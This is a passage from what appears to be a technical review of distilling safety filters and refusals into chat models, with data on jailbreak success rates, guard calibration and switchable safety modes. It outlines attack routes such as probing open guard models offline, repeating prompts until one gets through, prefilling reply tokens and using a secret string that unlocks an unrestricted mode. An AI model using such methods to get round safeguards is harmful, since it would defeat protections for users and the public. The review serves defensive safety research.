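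Attacks designed for one model are usually weaker when used on another. Li and colleagues' ResNet-18 student correctly labeled 83.0% of unaltered images, 66.9% of images altered to fool a robust WideResNet, and 56.5% of images altered by PGD to fool the student itself. The same transferred attack lowered the accuracy of a network trained without a teacher from 82.5% to 65.2%, a slightly larger drop, so learning from a WideResNet hadn't made the student more vulnerable to attacks designed for one.

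If a chat model was trained with an open guard such as Llama Guard, attackers can download the guard and study it for as long as they like, without an operator noticing repeated attempts. The guard's mistakes are then a good guide to where the chat model may be weak. Not every mistake will carry over, because the chat model must also write the harmful answer. The two models' weaknesses should overlap most where the guard approved harmful answers during the chat model's training.

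Keeping the filter private offers only partial protection. Carlini and Wagner point to earlier work in which attackers trained a substitute for a hidden model, found attacks on the substitute, and used them on the original. A distilled model is already a partial substitute for its filter. If a developer releases the distilled model's weights and still uses the private filter to protect another product, attackers could use the released model to look for inputs that the filter misses. The developer can estimate this risk before release by testing whether attacks that work on the student also work on the filter, and vice versa.

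## Do distilled refusals hold on unfamiliar prompts?

A chat model trained to copy a safer model's refusals can become less safe. In one experiment, a small Gemma model gave unsafe answers to 5.0% of harmful prompts before this training and 21.6% afterward. In another, a strong jailbreak method succeeded 63% of the time against student models that had learned from their teacher model's usual refusals, but 13% against those that had learned from clearer refusals.

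Studies of this subject mix two situations. A developer may use distillation to teach safety, as when building a filter into a model, or to teach something else, such as mathematics, and find afterward that the student refuses fewer harmful requests. The second result is weak evidence on whether a student can learn safety from a teacher, because the training wasn't meant to teach it.

### Refusals from o1-mini in ten languages

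Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, tried to train open chat models to refuse harmful requests in many languages. Most safety training is in English, and translating a harmful request can get a model to comply with it. The teacher was OpenAI's o1-mini, which gave unsafe answers to 3.1% of the test prompts. The team collected o1-mini's answers to about 28,000 prompts in ten languages and trained low-rank adapters for the open models to reproduce them. The students learned only from the text of the answers because OpenAI doesn't release o1-mini's probabilities.

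The test used 3,150 prompts from a different collection, MultiJail. GPT-4o judged each response safe, unsafe or invalid (incoherent or irrelevant). The table shows the share of unsafe responses.

| Student | Before | After distillation | Average of repeated runs | After distilling only simple refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 19.7% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 8.6% | 4.0% |
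| Llama-3-8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 12.4% | 5.9% |

The increases for Gemma and Qwen are far too consistent to be chance. Llama's increase isn't statistically significant, but its share of safe responses fell from 77% to about 71% in three of its four runs, mostly because more responses were invalid.

Larger students also became less safe. Unsafe responses rose from 4.8% to 11.6% for a 12-billion-parameter Gemma and from 3.2% to 11.6% for a 13-billion-parameter Llama, but only from 6.9% to 7.7% for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen. Training all of the small Gemma's weights instead of using adapters still left 19.8% of its responses unsafe, so adapters weren't the cause.

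Six of the test languages were absent from the training data, and Zhang, Liu and colleagues looked most closely at Swahili and Javanese. Before distillation, 87% of Qwen's answers in Swahili were invalid. Afterward, fewer were invalid and correspondingly more were unsafe, so the model had become more fluent without learning to refuse. Llama's unsafe responses, by contrast, fell by about 3% in both languages, and it gave 77% more safe responses in Javanese. Unfamiliar languages can't explain the whole problem, because Gemma's unsafe responses also rose from 2.9% to 16.9% in the group of widely used languages.

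### Why copying a safer model made the students less safe

Zhang, Liu and colleagues propose three causes. First, many of o1-mini's answers were "boundary" refusals, which are safe but discuss the dangerous subject at length. When asked whether Hitler had some good ideas, o1-mini mentioned motorways and jobs before explaining why they couldn't be separated from his crimes. The Gemma student answered the same question by listing several of his ideas and describing their appeal. Second, distillation may have amplified the teacher's occasional unsafe answers. Third, it may have caused catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a narrow task damages what a model already knew. All three students lost about 5 to 8 points on a test of school mathematics.

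The team tested only the explanation about boundary refusals. A language model labeled 57% of o1-mini's answers simple refusals, 33% boundary refusals and 10% neither. Students trained on the simple refusals alone were much safer, and the Qwen and Llama students became safer than before any distillation.

The Llama student's unsafe responses fell from 13.9% to 5.9%, while its mathematics score stayed about 8 or 9 points below the original. If general forgetting had caused the unsafe answers, they should have persisted along with the mathematics loss, yet Zhang, Liu and colleagues call forgetting the most important cause. The experiment can't separate the effect of boundary refusals from that of the teacher's unsafe answers, because the team also removed the "neither" group, which would include any unsafe answers. Gemma's rate of unsafe responses remained well above its original 5.0%, so something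 else must have damaged its refusals. The team also didn't measure over-refusal, and the improved students may have refused more harmless requests.

### A safe answer can be a bad example

In *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025) came closer to distilling a filtered system, because they trained student models on responses that a guard model had approved. They put 200 harmful questions into 20 existing jailbreak templates and collected responses from DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The guard, ReasoningShield, checks both the reasoning and the answer. They then trained four students, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 approved responses and 100 answers to harmless questions.

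The researchers attacked the students with two methods that weren't in the training data. PAP rewrites a harmful request as a persuasive argument. PAIR uses another language model to revise the request repeatedly based on the student's replies. The table shows results averaged across the four students.

| Training responses | Unsafe answers to plain requests | Unsafe answers under PAP | Unsafe answers under PAIR | Harmless questions refused |
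|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | 64.0% | 76.0% | 2.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1's usual responses | 10.5% | 49.0% | 63.0% | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1, told to look for risks | 1.5% | 7.0% | 26.0% | 5.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1, told to refuse at once | 1.0% | 3.0% | 13.0% | 7.5% |
| Short reasoning from GPT-4o | 3.5% | 3.5% | 13.5% | 6.9% |
| GPT-4o, using a list of harm categories | 5.0% | 0.5% | 7.0% | 9.4% |
| One fixed refusal, without reasoning | 30.0% | 26.0% | 38.5% | 4.8% |

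The usual responses taught the students to refuse plain requests but helped much less against jailbreaks. Zhang, Loye and colleagues traced this to a pattern they call weak vacillation. In its reasoning, the teacher firmly rejects the harmful request, then considers whether to go along with a harmless-looking part of the prompt, such as playing a character. A student that learns this pattern may comply with part of the request.

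ReasoningShield removed most other problems from the training data, but the share of responses with weak vacillation rose from 33% to 66%. Removing the other problems did not improve the 7-billion-parameter student. When the team also removed weak vacillation, the attack success rate fell from 45% to 21%.

The guard correctly classified these responses as safe to show to a user, but they were bad examples to train on. A filter used at deployment doesn't have this problem. Discarding every flawed response would have left only 6.6% of the data, so the team instead changed the instructions for the teacher, DeepSeek-R1. They told it to refuse harmful requests immediately and not consider other ways to fulfill them.

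Without the 100 harmless questions in its training data, the 7-billion-parameter student gave unsafe answers at most 2.0% of the time but refused up to 54.7% of harmless questions. The real over-refusal rate may be higher than the one in the table, because the harmless questions used in training and testing came from the same collection. The attack results are also rough, because each student was tested on only 50 harmful questions.

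### Reasoning about written rules

OpenAI's deliberative alignment goes further by teaching a model to reason about explicit safety rules. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) describes the process. The developer sorts training prompts by type of harm and writes a policy for each type. A reasoning model receives each prompt with the relevant policy, then writes its reasoning and an answer. The developer discards responses that a reward model scores poorly, then trains a student model to produce the remaining reasoning and answers without seeing the policy. Reinforcement learning often follows, with a safety judge providing the reward.

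The trained model doesn't need to read a long policy each time it answers a user. In effect, the developer distills a model, its rulebook and its filter into the trained model. OpenAI used the same model as teacher and student, while other researchers used a strong reasoning model to teach a weaker one.

OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models provide some evidence that this kind of training generalizes. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) reports that GPT-OSS-20B was trained with deliberative alignment. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 open models with attacks that included 56 jailbreak techniques and found that GPT-OSS-20B was the safest.

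Li, Zhen and colleagues also wrote the start of a model's reply for it, in words that assumed it would comply. On the AdvBench collection of harmful requests, GPT-OSS-120B gave no unsafe responses when it reasoned at length, but 35.2% of its responses were unsafe when it reasoned only briefly. Reasoning therefore gave some protection, but not against everything, since jailbreaks that combined encoded text with other tricks made attacks on GPT-OSS-20B about four times as successful. Other developers' models also differ from OpenAI's in many ways, so the comparison can't show how much of the safety came from deliberative alignment.

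Pathmanathan and Huang studied the harder case, in which a strong model teaches a weaker one. They combined seven teachers with six students of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Llama Guard 3 8B filtered the training data, supplied the reward and scored the results, so they had no independent judge. Larger and safer teachers didn't reliably produce safer students. Weak teachers also reduced students' general ability, by about half when a 1.5-billion-parameter model taught a 14-billion-parameter Qwen student.

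The students were also inconsistent. When Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight responses to each harmful prompt, many prompts that had first produced an unsafe answer produced a safe one more than half the time. An attacker who can repeat a question could therefore get an unsafe answer even from a student that usually refuses.

### Traces of the original model

Pathmanathan and Huang then compared each student with its original model, before distillation. For every response, they calculated the average KL divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities. They also measured how similar the two models' internal states were at the response's last token. Unsafe responses tended to have lower divergence and more similar internal states, and the researchers conclude that unsafe behavior came from the original model.

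They used this pattern to make the students safer. The system generated eight responses and chose the one for which the student's internal state differed most from the original model's. This reduced attack success rates by an average of 28% to 35% on three benchmarks, whereas choosing at random changed them by less than 3%. The improvement persisted after reinforcement learning. However, scores for mathematics and general knowledge fell by about 8% and 11%, and the system had to run the original model as well as generate eight responses.

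The evidence for the origin of the unsafe answers is correlational. Distillation taught the students a distinctive way to reason toward a refusal, so a typical refusal would differ from the original model's writing regardless of where the unsafe answers came from. Choosing the response that differs most from that writing may therefore only select the answers that look most like the training examples. Still, the results are what one would expect if the training had added a new behavior without fully replacing the old one.

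### When the lesson is mathematics

DeepSeek also used R1 to train smaller Qwen and Llama models to reason. Yamaguchi and colleagues note that R1 had safety training on 106,000 prompts labeled safe or unsafe. The smaller models learned from about 800,000 of R1's outputs, and DeepSeek mentions no safety training for them in its documentation.

*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these distilled models with ordinary chat models from the same families. On HADES, a collection of harmful requests, the attack success rate was 80% for the distilled models and 20% for the chat models. But the distilled models also refused more harmless questions about right and wrong (32%, compared with 0.5%) and leaked less personal information under attack (50%, compared with 97%).

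Some of the 60-point difference in attack success may not be a loss of safety, because some of the students started from models without safety training. According to Yamaguchi and colleagues, the 8-billion-parameter Llama student and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student started from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which aren't the chat models that Kini and colleagues used for comparison. For these students, the result mainly shows that learning to reason from R1 didn't give them a chat model's ability to refuse.

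A larger student is a better test because it started as an instruction-tuned chat model. Li, Zhen and colleagues attacked DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter Llama student by adding text to the prompt that imitated the start of a model's reasoning. On AdvBench, the attack succeeded 58.6% of the time against the student and 7.9% of the time against Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. But two Qwen students were more resistant to this attack after distillation, so distilling reasoning into a model doesn't always make it less safe.

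Yamaguchi and colleagues found that these students may deliberate little about whether to refuse. They chose prompts that the 8-billion-parameter Llama student sometimes refused and sometimes answered, depending on its reasoning, then fixed the opening of that reasoning and let the model continue. For one request about identity theft, the student almost always complied when the opening began "I'm trying to figure out how", and always refused when a similar opening contained "someone is asking me how". The same sentences had a similar effect on the Qwen student, perhaps because both students had learned the pattern from R1. GPT-OSS-20B settled on an answer more gradually. A distilled model's reasoning can therefore look careful even when its first few words determine the result.

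### The effect of the prompt template

Distillation can weaken a model's refusals even when the training data are harmless. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) distilled three chat models from larger models in the same families. They used about 15,000 ordinary instructions, such as requests for explanations or summaries.

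The researchers varied the prompt template, the format in which a model receives text. A chat template puts special markers around each message to show whether the user or the assistant is speaking. Some students trained with these markers and others without them, but all took the main safety tests with the markers, which deployed chat models normally use.

| Student | Benchmark | Attack success before | After training without chat markers | After training with chat markers |
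|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | HarmBench | 12.2% | 29.8% | 39.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 27.4% | 30.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | HarmBench | 11.6% | 14.3% | 19.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 19.2% | 51.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | HarmBench | 17.7% | 17.8% | 30.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 34.9% | 41.0% |

Students trained without chat markers kept more of their safety in every row, but they also learned less. For example, Gemma's instruction-following score rose from 22.4 to 23.6 without the markers and to 30.2 with them.

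Training without chat markers also hid some of the damage. When Budathoki and colleagues repeated SORRY-Bench without the markers, attacks on the Gemma student trained that way succeeded 41.0% of the time, compared with 19.9% for the original model. Attacks on the Llama and Qwen students also succeeded more often than on their original models, by 15 and 13 points. These students had kept their refusals mainly in the normal chat format, which their training hadn't used. A developer who tests only that format would miss the damage, but anyone who downloads the weights can use another.

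Budathoki and colleagues' results suggest that the combination of templates matters most, although they argue that the student's template matters more than the teacher's. The Llama student's attack success rate on HarmBench was 39.8% when both models used chat markers, but 11.4% or 13.4% when only one did, close to the original 12.2%. This may be because a mismatch makes the teacher's probabilities less useful, so the student changes less overall. The researchers don't report how well the mismatched students learned from their teachers, which would help to test this explanation.

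Ordinary fine-tuning can also make a model less safe. Fine-tuning on the same instructions with chat markers raised Gemma's attack success rate on SORRY-Bench to 53.2%, slightly more than distillation did. On HarmBench, though, fine-tuning raised Llama's rate to only 22.5%, compared with 39.8% for distillation. Fine-tuning had also undone the safety built into one of the 2020 chatbots, so a developer should test refusals again after any further training.

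### Starting from a blank student

All these students began as trained language models, and most could already chat. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) found that a student with random starting weights can behave very differently. The paper studies unlearning, which tries to remove a capability from a trained model. Most methods only suppress the capability, and a little further training brings it back.

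The researchers' central experiment used small models. A reference model learned English and Korean, while an "oracle" of the same design learned only English. They trained two students to match the oracle's probabilities, one starting from the reference model and the other from random weights. Both came to match the oracle almost perfectly. The researchers then trained both students and the oracle on Korean text. The student that started from the reference model relearned Korean quickly, but the other learned it about as slowly as the oracle. A similar experiment with arithmetic, in which multiplication and division were the unwanted skills, gave the same result.

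Two models can therefore give the same outputs while one retains a hidden capability. This matters for distilled filters because the student is often the model the filter was meant to protect. Training can teach it to refuse, but its weights still contain what it needs to write the harmful answer.

In practice, a developer has no oracle to copy, so Lee, Foote and colleagues suppressed the unwanted skill with existing unlearning methods and distilled the suppressed model into a randomly initialized student. The student again relearned the skill much more slowly than the suppressed model did.

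Training from scratch is expensive, so they also tried damaging the suppressed model's weights and repairing it by distillation. The damaged weights are

(1 − α) × θ + α × β × N

where θ stands for the suppressed model's weights, N is random noise, β sets the strength of the noise, and α runs from 0 for no damage to 1 for complete replacement. At its strongest setting, this method matched the robustness of a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, with 60% to 80% of the computing power. Weaker settings cost less but left the skill easier to recover.

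### What the unlearning result suggests about refusals

These experiments measured how quickly a model relearned a skill, and the main tests didn't cover refusals or jailbreaks. In *distillation robustifies unlearning*, an online discussion of the paper, someone asked whether distilling an aligned model would produce another aligned model. One of the paper's authors replied that the results "weakly suggest" that good behavior, including resistance to jailbreaks, would transfer and might even become more robust. The author hypothesized that a language model learns many characters, that safety training selects one, and that distillation might pass on mainly that one. The author also called for further work, was less sure about hidden goals, and warned that later training could introduce new problems.

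Another post by a member of the team, *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, extends the idea to models that only pretend to be safe. A blank student would learn to be what the teacher pretends to be, because it would see only the teacher's outputs. The author calls this explanation speculative. It also assumes that hidden traits don't pass between models with different starting weights, but Tang and colleagues found some transfer in their subliminal learning experiments.

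Distilled refusals could plausibly hold on unfamiliar prompts, and the evidence from models distilled from R1 doesn't refute this. Those models started from trained models that could already answer harmful requests, and the distillation data wasn't meant to teach refusals. A proper test would train a randomly initialized model on a safe chat model's outputs, then try new jailbreaks on both models.

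In the online discussion, a critic also argued that distilling an unlearned model is much like using a classifier to remove harmful text. One of the authors replied that a teacher's probabilities can reveal unwanted information even on harmless text, which is a problem for developers who rely on a filter to clean the training data. Suppose a teacher has learned that a company has data centers in two cities, and the developer removes every sentence about one of them from the training data. When the teacher processes a harmless sentence about the other, it may still assign some probability to the name of the removed city.

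In a preliminary experiment with simple stories, removing the unwanted material from the distillation data did not stop the student from learning it from the teacher's probabilities. The same approach worked when the unwanted material was Korean and the rest was English, probably because the two had little in common. Harmful and harmless chemistry have much more in common, so a filter that only decides which texts a student sees may leave dangerous knowledge in the teacher's probabilities. To prevent this, the developer would have to change those probabilities as well.

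### Which conditions made the difference

Zhang, Loye and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that distilled refusals can hold on unfamiliar prompts. Their student models resisted two kinds of jailbreak that weren't in the training data. Clear refusals also helped in the multilingual experiment. In both studies, the teacher's more nuanced responses made poor training data, even though most were safe.

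Training on one fixed refusal without reasoning left three of the four reasoning models easy to jailbreak. The fourth, Qwen3-14B, became very safe, but its score on programming problems fell from 63.9% to 25.9%. Short reasoning worked about as well as long reasoning, so the models apparently needed only a little explanation of why a request was harmful.

The student's starting point probably matters too. Before training, jailbreaks succeeded against the reasoning models most of the time, so they had a lot of room to improve. The small Gemma in the multilingual study already refused nearly everything it should, and further training mostly made its refusals worse, which may be why training it on even simple refusals made it less safe. Gemma models also lost the most in several other comparisons, possibly because of how Google trains them.

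A developer can control the training responses, the template and the choice of student, but none of these studies shows whether the best combination would match a filter. The most successful students trained on data that passed ReasoningShield, but Zhang, Loye and colleagues didn't run ReasoningShield as a filter against the same attacks. The remaining 13% attack success rate under PAIR could therefore be higher or lower than the rate for a filtered system.

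## Does the student know how sure to be?

A distilled model can match most of its teacher's verdicts and still be far too confident when it is wrong. Researchers have measured this in image and text classifiers, but the trials of chatbots with built-in filters didn't test for it. Also, a chat model's probability of refusing a request isn't an estimate of the probability that the request is harmful.

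### Measuring calibration

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort a filter's verdicts into bins by confidence and compare confidence with accuracy in each bin:

ECE = Σ over bins of (share of verdicts in the bin) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Confidence here is the probability the filter gives to its own verdict. A text that it scores as 2% likely to be unsafe therefore counts as a "safe" verdict with 98% confidence. This table uses made-up scores for 1,000 exchanges:

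| Average confidence | Verdicts | Correct | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 50 | 50% | 5 points | 0.25 points |
| 75% | 150 | 60% | 15 points | 2.25 points |
| 98% | 800 | 90% | 8 points | 6.40 points |

The ECE is 8.9%. Most of it comes from the last row, where the filter is almost certain but gets 80 verdicts wrong.

A filter can have a low ECE and still be useless. If 10% of exchanges are harmful, a filter that scores every exchange at 10% has an ECE of zero but doesn't separate harmful exchanges from harmless ones. Good calibration lets an operator choose a threshold based on how bad each kind of error is. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the operator should block any exchange with more than a 1% chance of being harmful. An overconfident filter might score an exchange at 0.5% when its chance of being harmful is 5%, and the operator would let it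 through.

### How well calibrated are guard models?

*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang et al., 2024) tested nine open guards on 12 collections of prompts and responses. Even the best-calibrated guards had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 14.4% on prompts (WildGuard) and 11.4% on responses (MD-Judge). Several guards gave most of their verdicts with over 90% confidence. The error also varied widely between collections. The original Llama Guard had an ECE of 9.0% on one set of prompts and 68.1% on the harmful requests in HarmBench.

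On jailbreak prompts, WildGuard had an F1 score of 92.8% but an ECE of 34.9%. An F1 score that high means at most about 13% of the verdicts were wrong, so overconfidence can explain at most about 13 points of the ECE. If both figures are right, the rest of the ECE came from correct verdicts that WildGuard gave too little confidence. A jailbreak may therefore distort a guard's scores without changing its verdict, which matters if a developer uses those scores for training.

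Calibration also depends on which model wrote the response. WildGuard's ECE was 9.2% on responses from a Qwen model and 37.3% on responses from Koala, an older chat model. A developer who plans to distill a guard should therefore measure its calibration on the student's responses.

Newer guards have similar calibration errors. *Safety Reconstructed* compared 13 guards on seven collections and found an average ECE of 13.8% for Qwen3Guard-8B and 12.7% for Llama Guard 4. Liu and colleagues used different collections, so the figures don't show whether guards are improving. Qwen3Guard also ran in its strict mode, so some of its error may come from a stricter policy than the one used for the labels.

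The paper's own LLaDA-Guard had the lowest average, 8.75%. Most guards predict a label from the text, but this one estimates how probable the text is given each label, safe or unsafe, and calculates its confidence from the ratio.

The same paper found that a guard's score for a response can depend heavily on the prompt. The researchers paired the same 250 safe responses first with safe prompts and then with unsafe ones. Qwen3Guard flagged 42 percentage points more of the responses when the prompts were unsafe. A student trained on such scores could learn to answer harmful requests with a fixed refusal instead of a safe and helpful reply.

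### How students acquire the wrong confidence

In *Beyond Dark Knowledge*, Medina, Honeine and colleagues (2026) distilled four large image classifiers into a small one, using pictures in 100 categories. They trained it on the teachers' soft targets, without true labels. They also tried mixup, which trains the student on blends of two images.

| Teacher | Teacher's ECE | Student's ECE, ordinary distillation | Student's ECE, with mixup |
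|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Large | 0.5% | 4.0% | 2.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | 1.7% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| ResNet152V2 | 6.2% | 6.1% | 5.0% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 2.9% | 3.1% | 3.6% |

After ordinary distillation, two of the students were overconfident or underconfident by almost exactly as much as their teachers. The ResNet teacher's average confidence was 6 points higher than its accuracy, and its student had the same gap. The ConvNeXt-Tiny teacher's average confidence was 3 points lower than its accuracy, as was its student's.

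The ConvNeXt-Large student became overconfident even though its teacher was well calibrated. The teacher was right 92% of the time, with an average confidence of 92%. The student was right only 83% of the time but had an average confidence of 86%. It matched the teacher's confidence more closely than the teacher's accuracy, which is a risk whenever a student is less capable than its teacher.

An overconfident teacher also gives the student less to learn from. Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Teacher Calibration in Knowledge Distillation*, write its output as

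(1 − k) × calibrated probabilities + k × true label

where k measures the overconfidence. If training gives weight λ to the teacher and 1 − λ to the true label, the label's total weight is really 1 − λ + λk. With λ = 0.5 and k = 0.6, the label gets 80% of the weight and the calibrated probabilities only 20%. The student might as well have trained mostly on plain labels.

Their experiments with 17 image teachers fit this account. The teachers' calibration error explained 92% of the variation in accuracy for one student design and 90% for another, while the teachers' accuracy explained 68% and 56%. However, these figures measure the students' accuracy, not their calibration. The formula also assumes the teacher is overconfident in the right answer. A guard that is overconfident in a wrong verdict would also teach the student that verdict.

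### When the student sees only one answer

Many developers train a student on a filter's verdicts and discard its scores, but the student can still learn how uncertain to be. In *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, Cui and Pei (2026) trained simple classifiers on only their teachers' top choices, and the students ended up about as uncertain as the teachers. Similar borderline inputs probably received different labels, so the students could learn to be uncertain about them.

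For language models, a similar loss occurs when the developer samples one response per prompt. Suppose a filtered system refuses a certain type of prompt 30% of the time, and the training set has only three such prompts. There is a 34% chance that none of the three responses is a refusal, in which case the student learns only to answer. The problem is worst for rare types of prompt, since with 1,000 such prompts the data would include about 300 refusals.

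Cui and Pei distilled GPT-2 into ten smaller students, using one sampled answer to each question in a biomedical collection. Each student's answers varied noticeably less than the teacher's. But the students differed from one another, and much more so when the researchers slightly changed their starting weights. A developer who trains one student and sees it give consistent answers could therefore mistake an answer it learned by chance for one the teacher gives consistently.

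The narrowing doesn't always happen. In another of their experiments, 20 students started from the same weights and trained on the same answers, and the students' answers varied slightly more than the teacher's.

When students trained on five answers per prompt instead of one, the variation in their answers followed the teacher's more closely (R² rose from 0.07 to 0.14), and their answers were closer to the correct ones. But the students didn't become more alike. The variance between them was 0.015 with one answer per prompt and 0.017 with five.

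### Remedies

The simplest remedy is temperature scaling, which takes the temperature T from distillation, chooses its value using labeled examples, and applies it to a finished model. For a filter with two labels, this divides the log-odds by T, so at T = 2 a confidence of 99% becomes about 91%. The verdict stays the same because scaling never moves a confidence across 50%.

The right T for one kind of text may be wrong for another. Liu and colleagues chose T for each guard on one set of prompts and applied it to the others. On responses, this lowered average ECE by 0.5 to 3.3 points for eight guards but raised it from 11.4% to 14.5% for MD-Judge. MD-Judge had been the best calibrated, so a correction for overconfidence may have gone too far.

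Developers can also improve a guard's calibration during training. In *Guarding the Meaning* (2025), training Llama Guard models to be less sensitive to wording cut their ECE on one benchmark by 35% to 40%. *UniGuard* (2026) added a calibration term to the training loss and tested a policy in which the guard decides only when it is confident enough and refers other cases to a person or a stronger model. Without the calibration term, the guard would have referred most cases.

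Mixup acts on the student instead. In Medina and colleagues' experiment, it lowered ECE for three of the four students and raised it for the fourth. On ImageNet, a larger collection of images, the weakest teacher had an ECE of 15.2% and its mixup student had one of 19.4%. The researchers also tested students on blurred and otherwise corrupted images but measured only accuracy on them, so the results don't show whether the better calibration holds on unfamiliar inputs.

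Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Uncertain Teacher*, did test unfamiliar inputs. Their method, calibrated uncertainty distillation, first trains the teacher to be less certain about difficult examples. Then, if the teacher's top choice is wrong, the method moves some probability from that choice to the right one. The amount is the smaller of

0.5 × p(wrong choice) and 0.7 × [p(wrong choice) − p(right choice)]

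If a guard gave a harmful text a 90% chance of being safe and a 10% chance of being unsafe, these amounts would be 0.45 and 0.56, so the student would learn from targets of 45% safe and 55% unsafe. The correction needs true labels, so it can't fix mistakes that nobody has found.

The researchers distilled BERT into smaller text classifiers. On a collection of banking questions, students trained with three earlier methods had an average confidence of 75% to 86% when they were wrong. The new method reduced this to 28%. They also tested whether low confidence could identify questions from outside banking. With a cutoff that accepted 95% of banking questions, the new student wrongly accepted 24% of one outside collection, compared with 30% for the best earlier method.

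These gains may not carry over to a filter. On news articles in four categories, the students' average confidence when wrong stayed at about 80%, and Kim, Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their method helps less when there are only two labels. A teacher that sorts banking questions into 77 kinds can show the student which alternatives are plausible, but a filter that chooses between safe and unsafe can convey only a single number. A filter that also classified the type of harm would give the student more information.

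Huang (2026), in *Foundations of Reliable Inference*, notes that distillation "does not necessarily transfer calibration" and describes a method with a statistical guarantee. The small model gives a set of possible probabilities instead of a single one, and the developer uses held-out examples to make the set wide enough to contain the large model's probabilities in, say, 90% of cases. Guarantees of this kind normally require new inputs to resemble the held-out examples, and an attacker's prompts may not. The set is also built to match the large model's probabilities, which may be wrong.

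### A score is not a refusal rate

Suppose a guard scores a borderline prompt as 30% likely to be harmful. That score reflects uncertainty about the prompt, but a filter with a 25% threshold will block it every time, and one with a 50% threshold will pass it every time.

A student that refuses the same prompt 30% of the time makes a new random choice whenever someone asks. If it refuses with probability r, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one answer in n attempts is 1 − rⁿ:

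| Chance of refusing each time | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70% | 99.8% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 90% | 10% | 41% | 65% | Over 99.9% |
| 99% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 63% |

Real models are inconsistent in this way. In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) trained a Llama model to refuse unsafe, unanswerable and otherwise unsuitable requests, then sampled five replies to each of 1,379 prompts. For 19% of the prompts, the model refused in some replies and answered in others.

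Some training methods, such as the soft prompts of Alfarra and colleagues, turn a guard's uncertainty directly into this kind of randomness. Training on thresholded verdicts would avoid this but discard the uncertainty. A developer could also make the student always choose its most likely next token. The same prompt would then always get the same reply, though a small change of wording might still produce a different one.

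A filter that checks responses doesn't fully solve the problem either, because each attempt produces a new draft and the filter may miss one. In the earlier made-up example, the filtered system gave a harmful answer 3% of the time, so someone who asked 50 times would have a 78% chance of getting at least one. Only a filter that checks the prompt gives the same result on every attempt, but an attacker can still reword the prompt.

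### Building a threshold into the model

An operator can change a filter's threshold immediately, for example making it stricter after a new attack or looser for a team of medical researchers. Safety trained into a model normally has no such setting, and each adjustment to the 2020 chatbots took another training run.

Even a filter offers this control only if its scores are spread out, because moving the threshold changes very little when nearly every score is 0 or 1. Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, built a guard that compares each exchange with several learned reference points for safe and harmful content. It combines the similarities smoothly, so the score can fall between 0 and 1.

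Jain and colleagues built an adjustable threshold into the chat model itself. In the training data, they put a special refusal token at the start of every refusal and a different token at the start of every other reply. The trained model therefore begins each reply with one of the two tokens. The operator can read the probability of the refusal token and force a refusal whenever it exceeds a chosen threshold. This probability is fixed for a given prompt, so the threshold also removes the randomness from the choice of token.

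The best results came from a separate token for each of five reasons to refuse. The team lowered the threshold to 10% for the two kinds of request that the model refused least reliably. Correct refusals rose from 85% to 90% for one kind and from 86% to 94% for the other, while wrongful refusals rose only from 11.6% to 11.9%. With a single token for all refusals, the same threshold raised wrongful refusals from 13% to 23%. The team chose these thresholds using the test prompts, so the benefit may be smaller on new ones.

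The token doesn't fully control the reply. The model answered in 29 of 1,048 replies that began with a single refusal token, and it refused in 46 of 323 that began with the answering token. Its predicted refusal rates were also poorly calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 27%, or 23% after temperature scaling. This ECE compares predicted refusals with actual ones, so even a value of zero wouldn't show that the model refused the right requests. Anyone who can write the start of the model's reply could insert the answering token. An operator can prevent this on a hosted service but not on a model that people download.

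*Efficient Switchable Safety Control in LLMs via Magic-Token-Guided Co-Training* (Si, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses secret strings to switch an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model between three modes. One gives safe and constructive answers, one refuses, and one answers without restrictions so that developers can test for weaknesses. The base model wrote a reply of each type to every training prompt, and the team then trained it to link each type to a random string in the operator's hidden instructions. In the safe mode, jailbreaks lowered the model's safety score by 3.8%, compared with an average of 21.5% for the other models tested. The team's own classifier assigned these scores, though it agreed with human reviewers on 97.5% of a sample of 2,540 responses.

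An operator can switch between these modes immediately, but there are only three. The team suggests that a separate moderation system could switch the model to refusal when it detects a risky prompt, which would mean running a filter again. The unrestricted mode is a risk because anyone who learns the string that activates it and can edit the hidden instructions can turn off the model's safety training.

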